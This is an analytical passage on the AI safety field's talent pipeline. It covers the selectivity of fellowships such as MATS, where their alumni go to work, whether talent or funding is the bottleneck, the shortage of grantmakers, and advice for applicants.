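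A lottery for the last few places would probably lower quality only slightly, because selection is already noisy. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. Applicants with high scores on a coding test were more likely to get in, but among those who got in, the score was almost unrelated to their mentors' ratings. The test could still be useful for screening the whole pool, since the people who got in had probably all done fairly well on it.

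When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited it with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills add something to the field, but a stronger CV or a reference may only help a fellow get a job that another applicant would have done equally well. Measuring the effect on the field would require finding out whether employers filled more posts or hired better people, as well as whether the fellows did well.

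### Do fellowships mainly supply AI companies?

One respondent to the February 2026 survey thought most fellowships acted as internship programmes for the leading AI companies. The respondent didn't object to that, but wanted more effort on experienced people who could start and lead organisations. Other critics worry that programmes meant to reduce the risk are training staff for the companies that create it.

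More than a third of the fellows in Anthropic's programme later join the company. Anthropic says that they joined to work on AI safety and that many other fellows now do safety work elsewhere. People on a company's safety team can study models that outsiders never see. Across fellowships in general, Clay estimated that 4.5% of alumni, or about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside explicit safety teams, while most of those still in AI safety were at nonprofits.

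If those estimates are roughly right, few alumni go directly into making AI more capable. But a charity might still be paying to train safety staff whom a rich company would otherwise have trained itself. This concern applies mainly to independent programmes such as MATS, because Anthropic pays for its own programme.

MATS's survey can't settle the dispute. Its table implies that about 81% of respondents work at leading AI companies and 95% at AI safety organisations, so the categories must overlap heavily. The survey's written summary gives lower figures for the safety organisations, and alumni who have done well are more likely to respond. Programmes could resolve much of the dispute by publishing how many alumni work for each employer and in what kind of job.

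### Is talent or money the limit?

Memos at the February 2026 summit showed broad agreement that a shortage of talent, not of funding, was holding the field back. Coefficient Giving agrees, describing top talent as "the bottleneck to progress" in *Project Tailwind*, its call for people to start new organisations.

This is hard to reconcile with the number of people funders turn away. The first round of Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, which welcomed individuals and required no legal entity, distributed $1 million to 33 of 581 applications in July 2026. That is 5.7%, the same rate as MATS. UK AISI, the government institute that runs the UK Alignment Project, reports that the project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

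The grantmaking.ai round supports both sides. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, but at least 58 of them got nothing, so money clearly limited this round. Funding all 58 at the average grant of about $30,300 would have cost another $1.8 million. That is less than 0.2% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, so the field as a whole had enough money for these projects, but the round didn't have access to it.

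The other 490 applications, 84% of the total, had no endorsement. The organisers screened out 143 of them. The lack of endorsements fits the claim that good projects are scarce, but it is weak evidence because busy reviewers may not have looked closely at the rest. To test the claim, a second set of reviewers could assess a random sample of the unendorsed applications and report how many deserved funding.

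Leaders who say talent is scarce seem to mean particular kinds of people. Hardly anyone claims the field lacks applicants for junior research programmes.

### Which people are missing

A shortage of mentors is probably one of the limits. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, so most mentors take only one or two. Giving all 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list the stipend and computing budget for summer 2027 would cost $2.7 million, plus housing and staff. A large funder could easily afford that, but finding the extra mentoring time would be harder, because the people who can supervise research are also the people new projects need to hire.

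Mentors are therefore scarce partly because there are few experienced research leads. Training more juniors doesn't fix this quickly, since each new fellow takes some of a senior researcher's time now and may need years to become senior. MATS found that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, and concluded that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection method does. But mentors may adjust their standards to each cohort, so stable ratings don't prove that quality stayed the same.

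Funders also want founders. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a post on behalf of Coefficient Giving, argues that there is no significant project for most of the activities that would help, mainly because funders receive no promising applications for them. Examples include building software to make AI development more secure and advising governments in important countries that the field has neglected.

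In September 2026 Coefficient Giving responded with Project Tailwind, which offers $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to $200 million or more to expand one. It encourages founders to pay themselves and their teams competitive salaries, and it pays a bounty for referring a successful founder.

These sums would have covered every unfunded project that the grantmaking.ai reviewers endorsed, but Tailwind wants something different from what most small applicants offer. Someone who can spend six months testing a lie detector may not want to hire 20 people or run an organisation. The field has several courses for people who might want to. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists Incubator Week, five days in San Francisco with up to $200,000 for teams that BlueDot backs. In 2026 MATS added a track for founders and field-builders.

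Critics also argue that the field trains too many researchers and too few people for its other jobs. One critic counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for people who didn't want to do research, and each of these accepted no more than 2% of applicants. As a result, people who narrowly miss out on a research programme may never find out that they would be excellent at advocacy or running an organisation. Employers then recruit managers from former researchers, because a research fellowship is the sign of commitment they recognise.

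A manager who had hired many people in the field disagreed with the last point, saying they could teach a researcher to manage people but couldn't teach an experienced manager enough technical knowledge to choose between research projects. The critic accepted this. It is a good reason to promote researchers to lead research teams, but it is much less convincing for jobs in fundraising, the media or government relations, where the manager may need to understand research without having done any. The newer tracks at MATS and GovAI suggest that programmes have accepted part of the criticism, but these tracks are still small compared with the research programmes.

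The shortage of grantmakers has the clearest figures. Coefficient's AI grant teams already have about $23 million per person to give away this year. In May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a Coefficient grantmaker, predicted that a new hire would direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If 5% of the new fortunes from AI companies went to AI safety, as in the earlier example, giving away the extra $1.85 billion a year would take between 18 and 62 more grantmakers at the rates the post predicted.

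The same post said that Coefficient often ends hiring rounds with fewer people than planned, which leaves money unspent for another year. A commenter found this puzzling because the Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits people part-time, some without years of experience in AI safety, and they move millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. The commenter argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this works, and that the Fund should stop if it doesn't. The commenter also named five organisations that could each use another $10 million.

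The Coefficient grantmaker replied that the two funders do different work. Most of the new staff's time would go to planning strategy, finding founders and helping them start organisations, which takes far longer per dollar than judging unsolicited applications. The grantmaker added that organisations can also have unmet needs because they want money from other funders, or because Coefficient hasn't had time to review them again. Even so, the reply supports the commenter's point that part-time evaluators could deal with more of the waiting list.

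This shortage affects small grants most. BlueDot's rapid grants total less than 3% of Coefficient's grant to Resolution. A grantmaker who judges success by dollars moved has little reason to read a request for $3,000, even an excellent one. BlueDot handles such requests with a 15-minute form and quick decisions, which is sensible when a careful review could cost more than the grant.

### How rejection and shortage fit together

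Employers who complain of a shortage and applicants who complain of competition can both be right. Suppose an organisation wants ten people who can each lead a research team, and a thousand apply, but only six can do the job. If the organisation finds and hires all six, it still rejects 994 people and has four empty posts.

Real organisations won't find all six, because selection is noisy. Some may also reject suitable people because they have nobody to manage them. The Coefficient grantmaker wrote that many generalist jobs suit recent graduates, but that the team can hire only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Another commenter noted that the four recent graduates named as examples had all attended Harvard or Oxford.

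Hiring also comes in bursts. Coefficient extended its May 2026 application deadline because too few people had applied. In September it still called staff time its main limit, but by 15 October its careers page listed no open jobs, and interested people could only leave their details.

The same person can also be counted several times. yeedrag counts as seven applicants across several programmes' totals, and someone who applies to MATS again counts twice. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants (26%) had applied before. Adding up every programme's rejections therefore greatly overstates how many people want to enter the field and can't.

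### What one more applicant adds

The neglectedness formula gives the value of one more person joining the field, not of one more person applying. If a fellowship will fill all its places anyway, a successful applicant adds only the difference between their work and that of the person they displaced. That difference is probably small near the cut-off. If an employer would otherwise leave a post empty, a suitable applicant adds one more person to the field.

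A newcomer can add much more by applying for a job that is hard to fill. An accountant might be one of 2,000 applicants for a research fellowship, but one of very few people who could run the finances of a new organisation. Before applying, applicants can ask the employer whether it filled all its posts last time and what the rejected candidates lacked. If they lacked several years of experience, a beginner will save time by applying elsewhere.

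Applying takes time, even for people who are accepted. If each of the 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 spent four hours on the general form, as yeedrag did in an earlier round, they spent about 8,800 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work. The commenter who questioned Coefficient's hiring had stopped encouraging friends to answer such appeals, because thousands of capable people apply and then learn that the organisation wanted someone else. Employers could prevent much of this wasted effort by stating the experience they need and publishing how many people applied and how many they hired.

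Applying to several programmes is still worthwhile for an individual. Someone who applies to four programmes with a 5% acceptance rate and one with 18% would have a 33% chance of at least one offer if the results were independent. Because programmes look for similar strengths, the average applicant's chance is lower, and a strong applicant's may be much higher. One applicant, yeedrag, saved time by reusing answers from the MATS form, and the Astra fellowship accepted the same references and coding score.

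A rejection is also weak evidence about someone's ability. MATS encourages people to reapply and says that many fellows got in only after several attempts. Returning applicants do better than first-timers, mostly because more of them get through the early stages. This may be partly because they have improved and partly because people who came close are more likely to try again. Someone who fails at the first stage twice with the same CV should probably spend a few months producing a piece of work, perhaps with a rapid grant, before applying again.
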